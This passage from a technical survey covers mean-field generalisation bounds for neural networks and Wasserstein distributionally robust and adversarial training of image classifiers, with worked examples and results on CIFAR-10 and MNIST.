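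E and colleagues also bound the difference between the two population objectives, |J(θₙ, ν) − J(θ*, ν)|, by order n^(−1/2). Their assumptions imply a faster rate of 1/n. The gradient of J(·, ν) is zero at θ*, so the difference grows only with the square of the distance between θₙ and θ*, and that square is of order 1/n. This matches the example with a constant output, where the loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by s²/n.

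The theorem guarantees that the sample problem has a solution near each stable solution for ν. It does not exclude other solutions, including ones that fit the sample well but generalise badly, and it does not show which solution gradient descent finds.

For networks with a distribution of neurons in every layer, Jabir and colleagues analyse the complete training algorithm. They train N neurons per layer on n examples for time S, with noise and steps of length at most h. The mean squared difference between the population loss of the trained network and that of the best regularised network is at most

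c (e^(−αS) + 1/n + 1/N + h),

where α > 0 is the convergence rate. The loss itself is therefore within order n^(−1/2) when the other terms are small. With 1,000 neurons per layer, going from 100,000 to a million examples hardly improves the bound, because the term 1/N dominates.

The rate in n does not depend on the dimension, because training uses the sample only through averages of gradients, and the error of each average is of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Jabir and colleagues use the smoothness of the model with respect to m to turn these errors into a bound on the network. The Wasserstein distance W₁ between the sample and the data distribution shrinks more slowly in high dimensions, because it measures the worst sampling error over all functions with slope at most 1, and some of these functions follow the gaps between the sample points.

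Like their convergence theorem, this bound needs strong regularisation, and the required strength may grow with the dimension in a real network. Jabir and colleagues also show that the expected squared population loss is small if the regularised network has a small training loss, but they assume the small training loss rather than prove it.

Both results require that one example's path through the layers does not depend on the other examples. Liao, Mészáros and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence analysis of controlled particle systems arising in deep learning*, allow the layers to depend on the distribution of the representations, as they do with batch normalisation, and add random noise shared by all examples. With a penalty on the squared weights, they prove that the optimal value and the best weights converge at a rate that is a power of n. The result holds for a short total depth, or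 for any depth under additional convexity assumptions.

The proof tracks how the optimal value changes when one example moves. The first derivative with respect to each example's position is of order 1/n. For short depths, the second derivative is of order 1/n when both derivatives are taken in the same example's position, and 1/n² when they are taken in the positions of two different examples. Each example therefore has a small effect, and moving one hardly changes the effect of another. The first-derivative estimate controls the optimal value, and the second-derivative estimate controls the best weights.

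### A claim to explain double descent

Bonnet and colleagues prove a bound for networks with one set of weights per layer and a penalty λ on their squares. If the data lie in a bounded region and λ is large enough, the population loss and the average loss on the sample differ by at most

C · W₁(νₙ, ν).

The proof strengthens their result that the best weights change continuously with ν by showing that the change is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance. Bonnet and colleagues note that Jabir and colleagues' rate is better because it does not depend on the dimension, but it requires the weights to be random.

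For the generalisation gap alone, a large λ is unnecessary. With fixed weights, the layers multiply the distance between two inputs by at most exp(L∫(1 + |θ_t|)dt), where L is a constant of the layer function. Trained weights cannot be too large, since their objective is at most that of zero weights. If M is the largest loss with zero weights, then λ∫|θ_t|²dt ≤ M, and the gap is at most

(slope of the loss) × exp(L(T + √(TM/λ))) × W₁(νₙ, ν).

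This holds for any λ > 0, but with L = T = M = 1 the exponential factor is about 7 for λ = 1 and about 60,000 for λ = 0.01. The strong penalty makes the best weights unique and stable.

Bonnet and colleagues present their bound as a rigorous explanation of double descent. The term usually means that, as a network gains parameters, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the network can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. They use the term more broadly, for the simultaneous fall of training and test error in networks with more parameters than examples.

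The bound does not explain the usual double descent curve. It does not contain the number of parameters, and it falls only when the sample gets closer to ν, usually because n grows, so it predicts neither a peak nor a second descent. It does show that infinitely many parameters need not cause overfitting, which departs from classical theory based on counting parameters.

The assumption of strong regularisation makes such a peak unlikely. In linear regression, the peak occurs when the number of weights is close to the number of examples. The sample then barely constrains the weights in some direction, so H has an eigenvalue near zero and a little noise in the labels moves the weights a long way. A penalty λ|w|² limits this movement by adding 2λ to every eigenvalue. In the neural ODE, λ must be large enough to make the objective strictly convex in the region that contains the best weights.

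The experiments of Bonnet and colleagues cannot settle the question, because they use points in the plane, which avoids the main weakness of the bound. Bonnet and colleagues trained simple classifiers by solving the equations of the maximum principle with a shooting method, which adjusts a guess at one end of the network until the condition at the other end holds. They report that the results fully confirm the double descent that their bound predicts. In the plane, W₁(νₙ, ν) falls almost as fast as n^(−1/2). In 100 dimensions, it can fall as slowly as n^(−1/100), and halving it would then take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples.

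### The input distribution and the amount of data

The formula trace(H⁻¹C)/n shows how the inputs determine the number of examples that a network needs. Take a linear network f(x) = w · x with independent inputs of variance q_j, label noise of variance s², and a penalty λ|w|². Ignoring the error that comes from shrinking the weights, the expected gap is

(2s²/n) Σ_j q_j/(q_j + λ).

An input counts as about one parameter if its variance is far above λ, and as almost none if its variance is far below λ. With 1,000 inputs of variance 1 and λ = 0.01, the counts sum to 990. If only ten inputs have variance 1 and the other 990 have variance 0.001, they sum to about 100, so about a tenth of the data gives the same generalisation gap.

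The saving is useful only if the labels depend on the inputs with large variances. The penalty multiplies the weight of an input with variance 0.001 by 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09. If the labels depend on such an input, the network loses most of the signal, and lowering λ to recover it also removes the saving.

#### Margins

Classification with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) for labels y = ±1, works differently. If some network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its outputs by a larger and larger number lowers the loss towards zero. There is no best network, and the influence function does not apply. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks Trained with the Logistic Loss* (2020), Chizat and Bach study which classifier training approaches as the weights grow. For infinitely wide ReLU networks with a sufficiently varied start, and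 assuming that the direction of the weights converges, it is the network that maximises

γ = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ)

among all networks with ∫ |a| |w| dm ≤ 1. The number γ is the margin.

This limit does not depend on how often each example occurs, since γ is a minimum over the examples. Reweighting the training data therefore changes the course of training but not the classifier it converges to, whereas moving the examples that lie closest to the boundary can change that classifier. For inputs of length at most r, the standard bound on the error rate is of order r/(γ√n), so the number of examples required for a given error bound is proportional to (r/γ)² and quadruples when the margin is halved.

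If the label depends only on a few directions of the input, the neurons can align their weights with these directions, and the margin does not depend on the input dimension. Training only the output weights keeps the features fixed, and the resulting classifier has no such guarantee. Chizat and Bach's theorem does not give the time training takes to approach the limit.

#### Sparse parity

The parity problem is a stricter test of whether training finds the relevant inputs. The input has d independent coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of k unknown coordinates. Knowing fewer than k coordinates gives no information about the label.

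Kernel methods do badly here because their features are fixed. A kernel method outputs a weighted sum of n fixed functions, one per training input, so its possible outputs form a space of at most n dimensions. The target functions, one for each choice of k coordinates, are uncorrelated with each other, so on average over these targets the method can capture at most n/(d choose k) of the target's variance. For d = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 targets, and a kernel method trained on 10,000 examples captures at most about 6% of the variance on average, although in principle about 18 bits of information are enough to identify the correct coordinates.

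Suzuki, Wu, Oko and Nitanda showed in 2023 that the number of examples needed by mean-field Langevin dynamics, the noisy training of wide two-layer networks, grows as a power of d whose exponent does not depend on k. The computation can still grow exponentially with d. In *Improved Statistical and Computational Complexity of the Mean-field Langevin Dynamics under Structured Data* (2024), Nitanda, Oko, Suzuki and Wu let the coordinates have different sizes. They prove that fewer examples and neurons can suffice if the largest coordinates determine the label. Changing coordinates according to the covariance of the gradients makes the required width independent of k. They also prove a lower bound on the error of kernel methods, which applies to lazy training.

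The relative entropy K in the bound 2√(CK/n) gives an intuition for this result. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and the input has 100 irrelevant coordinates, all ±1. A neuron with random weights of standard deviation 1 receives noise of size about 10 from them. Narrowing each weight's distribution to a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the noise to about 1, but adds about 1.8 per weight to K, or 181 in total. If the irrelevant coordinates are ±0.1 instead, the noise is already about 1, so the weights can keep their prior distribution and add nothing to K. Shrinking the relevant coordinates increases K. At a tenth of the size, they need weights ten times as large, and the relative entropy from shifting a Gaussian weight away from zero rises a hundredfold. The number of examples required by this bound is proportional to K.

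In *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025), Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu extended the idea beyond parities to labels that depend on a few unknown directions of the input. The number of examples needed grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, roughly the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along the relevant directions. In the worst case, computation still grows exponentially with this effective dimension. They obtain polynomial training time only under further assumptions, with the weights restricted to a curved surface such as a sphere. A favourable input distribution can therefore greatly reduce the data a network needs, but the time to find the relevant directions may remain the bottleneck.

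## Training against the worst nearby distribution

A network with a small generalisation gap does well on new examples from ν, but it may fail if the examples later come from a slightly different distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for this during training. It looks for the network whose highest risk over all nearby distributions is as low as possible:

min over m of [ max over ν′ with W_p(ν, ν′) ≤ δ of R(m, ν′) ].

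The distributions ν′ that satisfy the condition form a Wasserstein ball of radius δ around ν. In training, the sample νₙ replaces ν. We can picture an attacker who knows the network and can shift the data distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most δ. Bartl and colleagues trace the use of Wasserstein balls to a 2007 paper by Pflug and Wozabal on investment decisions. A ball defined by relative entropy would be much more restrictive, since around νₙ it contains only reweightings of the n training examples.

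In most of this research, the attacker can change inputs but not labels. Formally, the distance between two examples with different labels is infinite.

Suppose the label is y = x, the inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and the network is f(x) = 0.5x, which has a squared-error loss of 0.25. Let p = 2 and δ = 0.1. If the attacker moves every input x to 0.9x, the root mean square distance is 0.1, which uses the whole budget. The network now outputs 0.45x while the label is still x, so the loss rises to 0.55² = 0.3025. No attack within this budget gives a higher loss, because shifting the input by Z changes the error from −0.5x to −0.5x + 0.5Z, whose root mean square is at most 0.5 + 0.05. Independent zero-mean noise of the same size would raise the loss only to 0.2525.

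### A price in place of the budget

Searching over every distribution in a ball looks hopeless, but the problem has a dual form with one unknown number and a separate search for each example. For p = 2 it is

max over ν′ of R(m, ν′) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λδ² + ∫ max over x′ of { ℓ(m, (x′, y)) − λ|x′ − x|² } ν(dx, dy) ].

A penalty of λ|x′ − x|² for moving an input from x to x′ now replaces the fixed limit on how far the attacker can move the inputs. For each example, the attacker picks the x′ that maximises the loss minus this penalty.

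Half of this equality is easy to prove. For any λ ≥ 0, an attack within the budget incurs a transport penalty of at most λδ². Its risk minus that penalty is at most the integral, so its risk is at most the integral plus λδ², which makes the right-hand side an upper bound. It is harder to prove that the best λ makes the bound exact. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, states this for losses that grow at most quadratically with the input. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give a version for any loss that is bounded below and any transport cost that is zero when a point does not move.

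In the example, the attacker's best move under penalty coefficient λ takes x to x − x/(4λ − 1), and the right-hand side becomes 0.01λ + λ/(4λ − 1). This is smallest at λ = 2.75, where every input moves by a tenth of its value and the total is 0.0275 + 0.275 = 0.3025, as before. If λ is 0.25 or less, the loss rises faster than the penalty and the attacker would move inputs without limit.

### Ordinary adversarial training

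Around 2013, researchers discovered that someone who knows an image classifier can make it fail by changing an image so slightly that people do not notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, replaces each training image with the worst image within a distance δ of it. Madry and others gave it this form in 2018:

min over m of ∫ [ max over x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ δ of ℓ(m, (x′, y)) ] ν(dx, dy).

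Adversarial training is DRO with p = ∞. W_∞ is the longest distance that any mass must travel under the best transport plan, so a ball of radius δ lets every input move by at most δ. Moving one image less does not let the attacker move another further. The maximum can therefore be taken separately for each example, inside the average.

For finite p, the attacker can move some images further than δ if it moves others less. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this a distributional attack, and calls the usual kind, which moves every image by at most δ, a pointwise attack. Suppose a classifier gets every image right and each image lies at distance 1 from the nearest image that it would classify wrongly. A pointwise attack with δ = 0.5 changes none of its answers. A distributional attack with p = 2 and the same δ can move a quarter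 of the images by 1 and leave the rest alone, which lowers the accuracy to 75%. The distributional attacker is at least as strong as the pointwise one, because any attack that moves every image by at most δ also has a root mean square distance of at most δ.

### The extra loss at a small radius

For small δ, Bartl and colleagues found an explicit formula for the loss after the worst attack. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, it is

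R(m, ν) + δ ( ∫ |∇ₓℓ(m, (x, y))|^q ν(dx, dy) )^(1/q),

with an error that is small compared with δ.

To see why, take p = 2. To first order, the loss rises by at most the root mean square length of the gradient times the root mean square distance the inputs move, and that distance is at most δ. The attacker reaches this bound by shifting each input in proportion to its gradient, so the inputs to which the loss is most sensitive move furthest. For p = ∞, the exponent q is 1, every input moves the full distance δ, and the gradient's average length replaces its root mean square.

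In the example, the gradient of the loss is −0.5x, with a root mean square of 0.5. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30, close to the exact 0.3025. Gao proves that for p = 2 the formula's error is at most hδ² if h bounds the rate at which the gradient changes with the input. Here h = 0.5, so the error is at most 0.005.

The formula can underestimate the worst-case loss when a network fits the data perfectly, because the gradient of the squared error is then zero. For f(x) = x, it predicts no increase in loss, but the true worst-case loss is δ². A small predicted increase on memorised training data is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

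Bartl and colleagues then consider training the network against the attacker. They assume that 1 < p < ∞, that the loss has a continuous gradient in the input that does not grow too fast, and that optimal networks exist and converge as δ shrinks. To first order in δ, the lowest worst-case loss then rises at the rate the formula gives for the network with the lowest ordinary risk. If several networks tie, the rate is that of the one with the smallest gradient norm. Apart from choosing between tied networks, training against the attacker therefore gives no first-order improvement in worst-case loss.

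The gain and the cost are both easy to calculate if we add noise of variance 1 to the labels, so that y = x plus noise. A network with slope w between 0 and 1 has the worst-case loss

(wδ + √((1 − w)² + 1))².

| Slope, at δ = 0.1 | Loss on clean data | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for clean data) | 1 | 1.21 |
| 0.90 (best against the attacker) | 1.010 | 1.199 |

Robust training lowers the worst-case loss by 0.011 and raises the clean loss by 0.010. Bartl and colleagues also give a formula for how fast the best parameters change with δ. In this example the rate is −1, which matches the fall in the slope. Large neural networks can gain much more from robust training, probably because they can fit the same training data in many ways that differ greatly in steepness.

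### Finding the attack during training

The early method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, from 2017, fixes the price λ in advance and drops the budget. The dual form then becomes an average over the training examples:

min over m of (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ of { ℓ(m, (x′, yᵢ)) − λ|x′ − xᵢ|² }.

For each example, the algorithm takes a few steps of gradient ascent on x′, then one step of gradient descent on the weights at the altered input. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains that the convergence proof requires a large penalty on moving x′ away from the original input. The ascent is reliable only if the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss in x′, so that the penalised loss has a single peak. A large penalty also keeps x′ close to the original input, so the theory covers only mild attacks.

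Another difficulty is that the radius δ corresponding to a penalty λ can't be determined from λ alone. In the example without label noise, λ = 2.75 corresponds to δ = 0.1 at slope 0.5 but only about 0.046 at slope 0.9, so the attacker gets weaker as the network learns.

#### Noisy attackers

One way to escape the need for a high price is to add an entropy term to the attacker's problem. The attacker then sends each input to a whole distribution of points, with density proportional to

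exp( { ℓ(m, (x′, y)) − λ|x′ − x|² } / s ),

where s is the strength of the entropy term. The distribution of neurons under noisy training has the same exponential form, and noisy gradient steps can sample from this one in the same way. Wang's proofs replace the single-peak condition with a log-Sobolev inequality, which allows several peaks, though the constant can be very poor if they are far apart. His simpler algorithm runs the sampler almost to completion before each update of the weights. To halve the size of the remaining gradient, it needs about 64 times as many gradient computations. A second algorithm updates samples and weights together and needs about 16 times as many iterations, in an analysis that assumes infinitely many samples per input.

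*Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) uses eight noisy copies of each input. In the second version of the method, copies with a high penalised loss also multiply while the others die out, which helps the attacker escape a poor local maximum. Wang reports a flaw in the convergence proof, in which a constant step size left an error term that did not vanish. The theorem now uses a step size that shrinks as the planned number of steps grows.

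#### Following the small-radius formula

Bai and colleagues build an attack directly from the formula of Bartl and colleagues. For p = 2 and ordinary Euclidean distance, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and the root mean square G of the gradient lengths over all images.
2. Move each image along its gradient by a small step size times its gradient length divided by G.
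3. If the root mean square distance from the original images exceeds δ, bring the images back within the budget.

When p = ∞ and distance is the largest change in any pixel, the same procedure reproduces two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent.

When an attacker has one budget to share across all images, the usual training losses lead it to waste part of that budget. Cross-entropy loss keeps rising on images that the network already misclassifies, so the attacker keeps perturbing them even though this causes no new errors. Bai and colleagues instead use a loss that is flat on misclassified images.

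Bai, He and colleagues extended their attack into a training method in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The method's objective is the ordinary loss plus six times a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. G depends on the whole training set and changes with every weight update, so the method re-estimates it from a random tenth of the training images before each update. Each batch gets a share of the budget in proportion to its gradients.

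#### Two distributions that evolve together

The algorithms so far adjust the weights of a given network and offer no guarantee of finding the best one. García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, treat the network and the attack alike as distributions. For wide two-layer networks they study

min over m of max over ν′ of [ R(m, ν′) − λ W₂(ν, ν′)² ].

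The scheme gives each training example several movable copies, each with a weight. Copies climb the penalised loss while neurons descend the risk. At the same time, copies with an above-average penalised loss gain weight at the expense of other copies of the same example. The weights of one example's copies always add up to its original weight, so the attacker cannot change how often each original example occurs. Neurons also gain or lose weight. In the limit of many neurons, their distribution follows

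∂m/∂t = η div(m ∇g) − κ m (g − ∫ g dm),

where g(θ) is the effect on the risk of adding neurons at θ, η is the speed of movement and κ is the speed of reweighting. The first term is the Wasserstein gradient flow of ordinary training. The second lets mass pass between distant clusters of neurons, which movement alone cannot achieve.

García Trillos and García Trillos prove that the scheme with finitely many neurons and copies converges to its limiting equations over any fixed training time. They also prove that the limit eventually comes within any chosen ε of a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The network's worst-case penalised loss then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most ε. The network is the average of m over the whole training time, so it pools the neurons from all moments of training. The theorem assumes a loss that is convex in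 the output, smooth activation functions, and parameters and data in bounded regions. It also requires that neurons and copies start spread over their whole regions and that η decays.

The condition on η requires its integral over all time to be less than ε/(4(L + M)²), where L and M are the constants that bound the objective and its derivatives. With L = M = 1 and ε = 0.01, no neuron can then move further than about 0.0006. The proof relies almost entirely on reweighting neurons that already cover the region, and the number of neurons needed to cover it grows exponentially with its dimension D. A second theorem allows the copies to start anywhere and move at full speed if the penalty λ is high enough, but the neurons must still start spread out and move little. Neither theorem gives the training time.

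For a two-layer ReLU network under a W₁ budget, Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, rewrite a convex version of the training problem so that a standard solver finds its global optimum. They use this method to forecast the hourly electricity consumption of buildings. It does not extend to deep networks.

### Experiments on images

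Bai and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes, with networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist pointwise attacks. A pointwise attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range, reduced the average accuracy of the leading networks to 57.7%. Their distributional attack with the same radius reduced it to 45.5%. With Euclidean distance and a radius of 0.5, the accuracies were 75.8% under the pointwise attack and 61.7% under the distributional one. The results depended heavily on the loss. With the cross-entropy loss, the distributional attack at 8/255 left an accuracy of 61.3%, so it did less damage than the pointwise attack, although in theory it should do more.

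The formula also gives a quick estimate of the minimum share of accuracy that survives an attack. A large fall in accuracy requires the average loss to rise far towards its level on misclassified images, and the formula limits that rise. If the average loss is 0.5 overall and 2 on misclassified images, and the formula limits the rise to 0.15, at least (2 − 0.65)/(2 − 0.5) = 90% of the original accuracy remains. For the largest network type, the estimate took 1.5 seconds per hundred images, compared with about 40 minutes for the standard set of attacks. The estimate is valid only for small δ, and it assumes that attacks hardly change the average loss within the correctly classified and misclassified groups. At 8/255, it was too high to be a lower bound for some networks.

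In 2025, Bai and colleagues trained each of five RobustBench networks for up to 20 more passes through the original CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this extra training, with attacks of radius 8/255.

| Data for the original training | Clean images | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, 100 epochs | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
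| Original images, 115 epochs | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| With outside images, 400 epochs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| With 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| With 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Accuracy under distributional attacks rose for all five networks, by 1 to 10 points. Accuracy under pointwise attacks rose for the two networks previously trained only on the original images and fell for the other three, and clean accuracy fell for all five. Bai and colleagues summarise this as maintaining pointwise robustness, which overstates the result for the three networks where it fell. The table shows the best of several settings for each network. Some other settings reduced accuracy severely, in the worst case to 18.7% for the fourth network under distributional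 attack. The test used essentially the same attack as the training, so a different attack might give lower final figures.

Xu and Zhu compared five training methods on MNIST with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The table gives the test error in per cent under a pointwise attack that can change each pixel by up to the stated amount.

| Training method | No attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
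| Ordinary training | 0.92 | 3.48 | 11.05 | 27.70 |
| Fixed price, no entropy term | 0.98 | 3.58 | 11.54 | 29.18 |
| Entropy term, solved through the dual | 1.00 | 3.13 | 8.86 | 21.29 |
| Entropy term, noisy copies | 0.92 | 2.81 | 7.57 | 17.79 |
| Entropy term, noisy copies that multiply or die | 0.92 | 2.68 | 7.41 | 17.30 |

The noisy copies reduced the error at the strongest attack by more than a third without raising the error on clean images. Letting copies multiply or die made a difference of only 0.5 points, well within the variation between runs. The fixed-penalty method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi was no better than ordinary training. Xu and Zhu say this is to be expected because the method relies on a convexity condition that fails for such networks.

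The five methods do not include standard adversarial training with a fixed limit per image, so the table does not show whether the new methods improve on the usual defence. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 gave larger gains. Under a pixel change of 0.015, the error was 90.7% after ordinary training and 34.1% after training with copies that multiply or die, but the error on clean images rose from 6.4% to 11.1%.

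### Why clean accuracy falls

In the example with noisy labels, a small δ raises the clean loss only slightly, because that loss grows with the square of the change in slope. A large δ can make the network useless. Without label noise, the worst-case loss at slope w is (wδ + 1 − w)², and the best slope remains 1 for every δ below 1. At δ = 1 the attacker can move every input to zero, erasing all the information the inputs carried. For δ above 1, the best network ignores its input and always outputs zero, with a clean loss of 1. Gao warns of this over-conservatism in general terms. Practitioners usually choose the radius by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data.

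More data may reduce the conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the networks trained on millions of synthetic images started with the highest values of both. The networks also differed in training method and training time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

### From the sample to the true distribution

During training, the attacker moves the sample νₙ, but we want protection around the true distribution ν. For pointwise attacks, the worst loss within δ of an example is another loss function, so a network can overfit it like any other. The worst-case loss then keeps falling on the training images while it rises on new ones. Distributional attacks also introduce a small bias. By the dual form, the worst-case risk is a minimum of functions linear in ν, so it is concave in ν. The worst-case risk on the sample is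 therefore too low on average, even for a network chosen before the sample is drawn. To limit overfitting, Bai and colleagues perturbed the weights before the extra training and kept the version of each network that did best on 10,000 held-out images.

Early theory protected against sampling error by making the ball large enough to contain ν with high probability. In d dimensions, the radius must then be of order n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, this expression is 0.996, so the ball has hardly shrunk. The 2023 out-of-sample guarantee of Bai and colleagues has the same weakness. Its failure probability contains the factor exp(−Knε^3072), where K is a constant and ε is the tolerated distance between the sample and the true distribution. For ε = 0.1, no realistic sample size makes this factor small.

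Gao shows that a much smaller radius, of order 1/√n, is enough for generalisation. With high probability, every network in the class then satisfies

R(m, ν) ≤ (worst-case risk around νₙ) + (a term of order 1/n),

up to logarithmic factors. The ball no longer needs to contain ν. For a single network, the difference between true and sample risk is typically the standard deviation of the loss divided by √n. For suitable data distributions, a loss that varies gently with the input has a small standard deviation, so a constant times the gradient norm bounds this difference. By the small-radius formula, the attacker adds δ times the gradient norm, which covers the sampling error once δ is a suitable multiple of 1/√n. For 50,000 images, 1/√n is about 0.0045. The result assumes p between 1 and 2 and data with sufficiently light tails, and it protects only against the randomness of the sample.

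For protection against an actual attacker, the radius must stay fixed as n grows. Birrell and Shen prove that the trained network's worst-case risk around ν then exceeds the lowest possible value by more than 4Dₙ + ε with probability at most

exp(−nε²/(2β²)),

if training reaches the exact minimum of the worst-case risk on the sample. Here β is the largest possible loss, and Dₙ measures how rich the class of networks is and falls like 1/√n. The theorem needs independent examples and a loss that is Lipschitz in the input. The radius does not appear in the bound, whereas one earlier bound got worse as the radius shrank and others did not go to zero as n grew. It also covers softer limits, under which an input may move a distance δ freely and further at a cost. For standard adversarial training, the measure of richness is no larger than for ordinary training, and for most softer limits it grows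 only modestly. Birrell and Shen conclude that robust training does not significantly weaken the statistical guarantee.

That conclusion compares two upper bounds, and for large networks both may be too weak to be useful. With β = 1, n = 50,000 and a failure probability of 5%, ε is only 0.011, but standard estimates of richness grow with the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, they make Dₙ roughly 12 × √(1,000,000/50,000), or about 54, while the loss never exceeds 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out overfitting in networks of the usual size.

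### Shifts outside the ball

All these guarantees hold only within the ball, and ordinary changes in the data can easily fall outside it. Suppose a new camera raises every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, which most people would hardly notice. This change has a Euclidean length of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8, more than five times the usual radius of 0.5. It also exceeds the limit of 8/255 per value. The network may handle the brighter images well, but its robust training does not guarantee this. That training prepares it for precise patterns along its own gradients, which no camera would produce by accident.

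Changes in frequency fit even less well. Since moving any mass between labels makes the distance infinite, a distribution in which one class has become more common lies outside a ball of any radius. For p = 2, the ball does allow reweighting within a class, but only slightly when the images are far apart. If two images are a distance of 10 apart, a radius of 0.5 allows only 0.25% of the total mass to move from one to the other. The distribution at the hospital with older patients would therefore lie far outside the ball.

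Birrell and Shen analyse a remedy that combines the two kinds of change. The attacker first reweights ν to some η, at a cost such as the relative entropy, and then moves the inputs of η at a transport cost. With relative entropy and a total budget r, the worst-case risk is

min over λ > 0 of [ λr + λ log ∫ exp(ℓ_λ(x, y)/λ) ν(dx, dy) ],

where ℓ_λ(x, y) is the highest loss, after payment, that the attacker can reach from the example (x, y). The exponential puts more weight on the examples where the attack succeeds best. Birrell and Shen cite experiments in which this reweighting improved on adversarial training alone, and they prove finite-sample guarantees for classification.

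Such a ball can contain the change in patients. If their share rises from 30% to 60% and nothing else changes, the relative entropy is 0.6 log 2 + 0.4 log(4/7), or about 0.19, so a budget of r = 0.2 is enough. But r still has to be chosen before the shift occurs. A change in the rule can lie outside the ball for every r. If doctors start to diagnose a disease from images they used to call healthy, the same inputs get labels they never had in ν. Reweighting cannot create these examples, and the transport cost between labels is still infinite.
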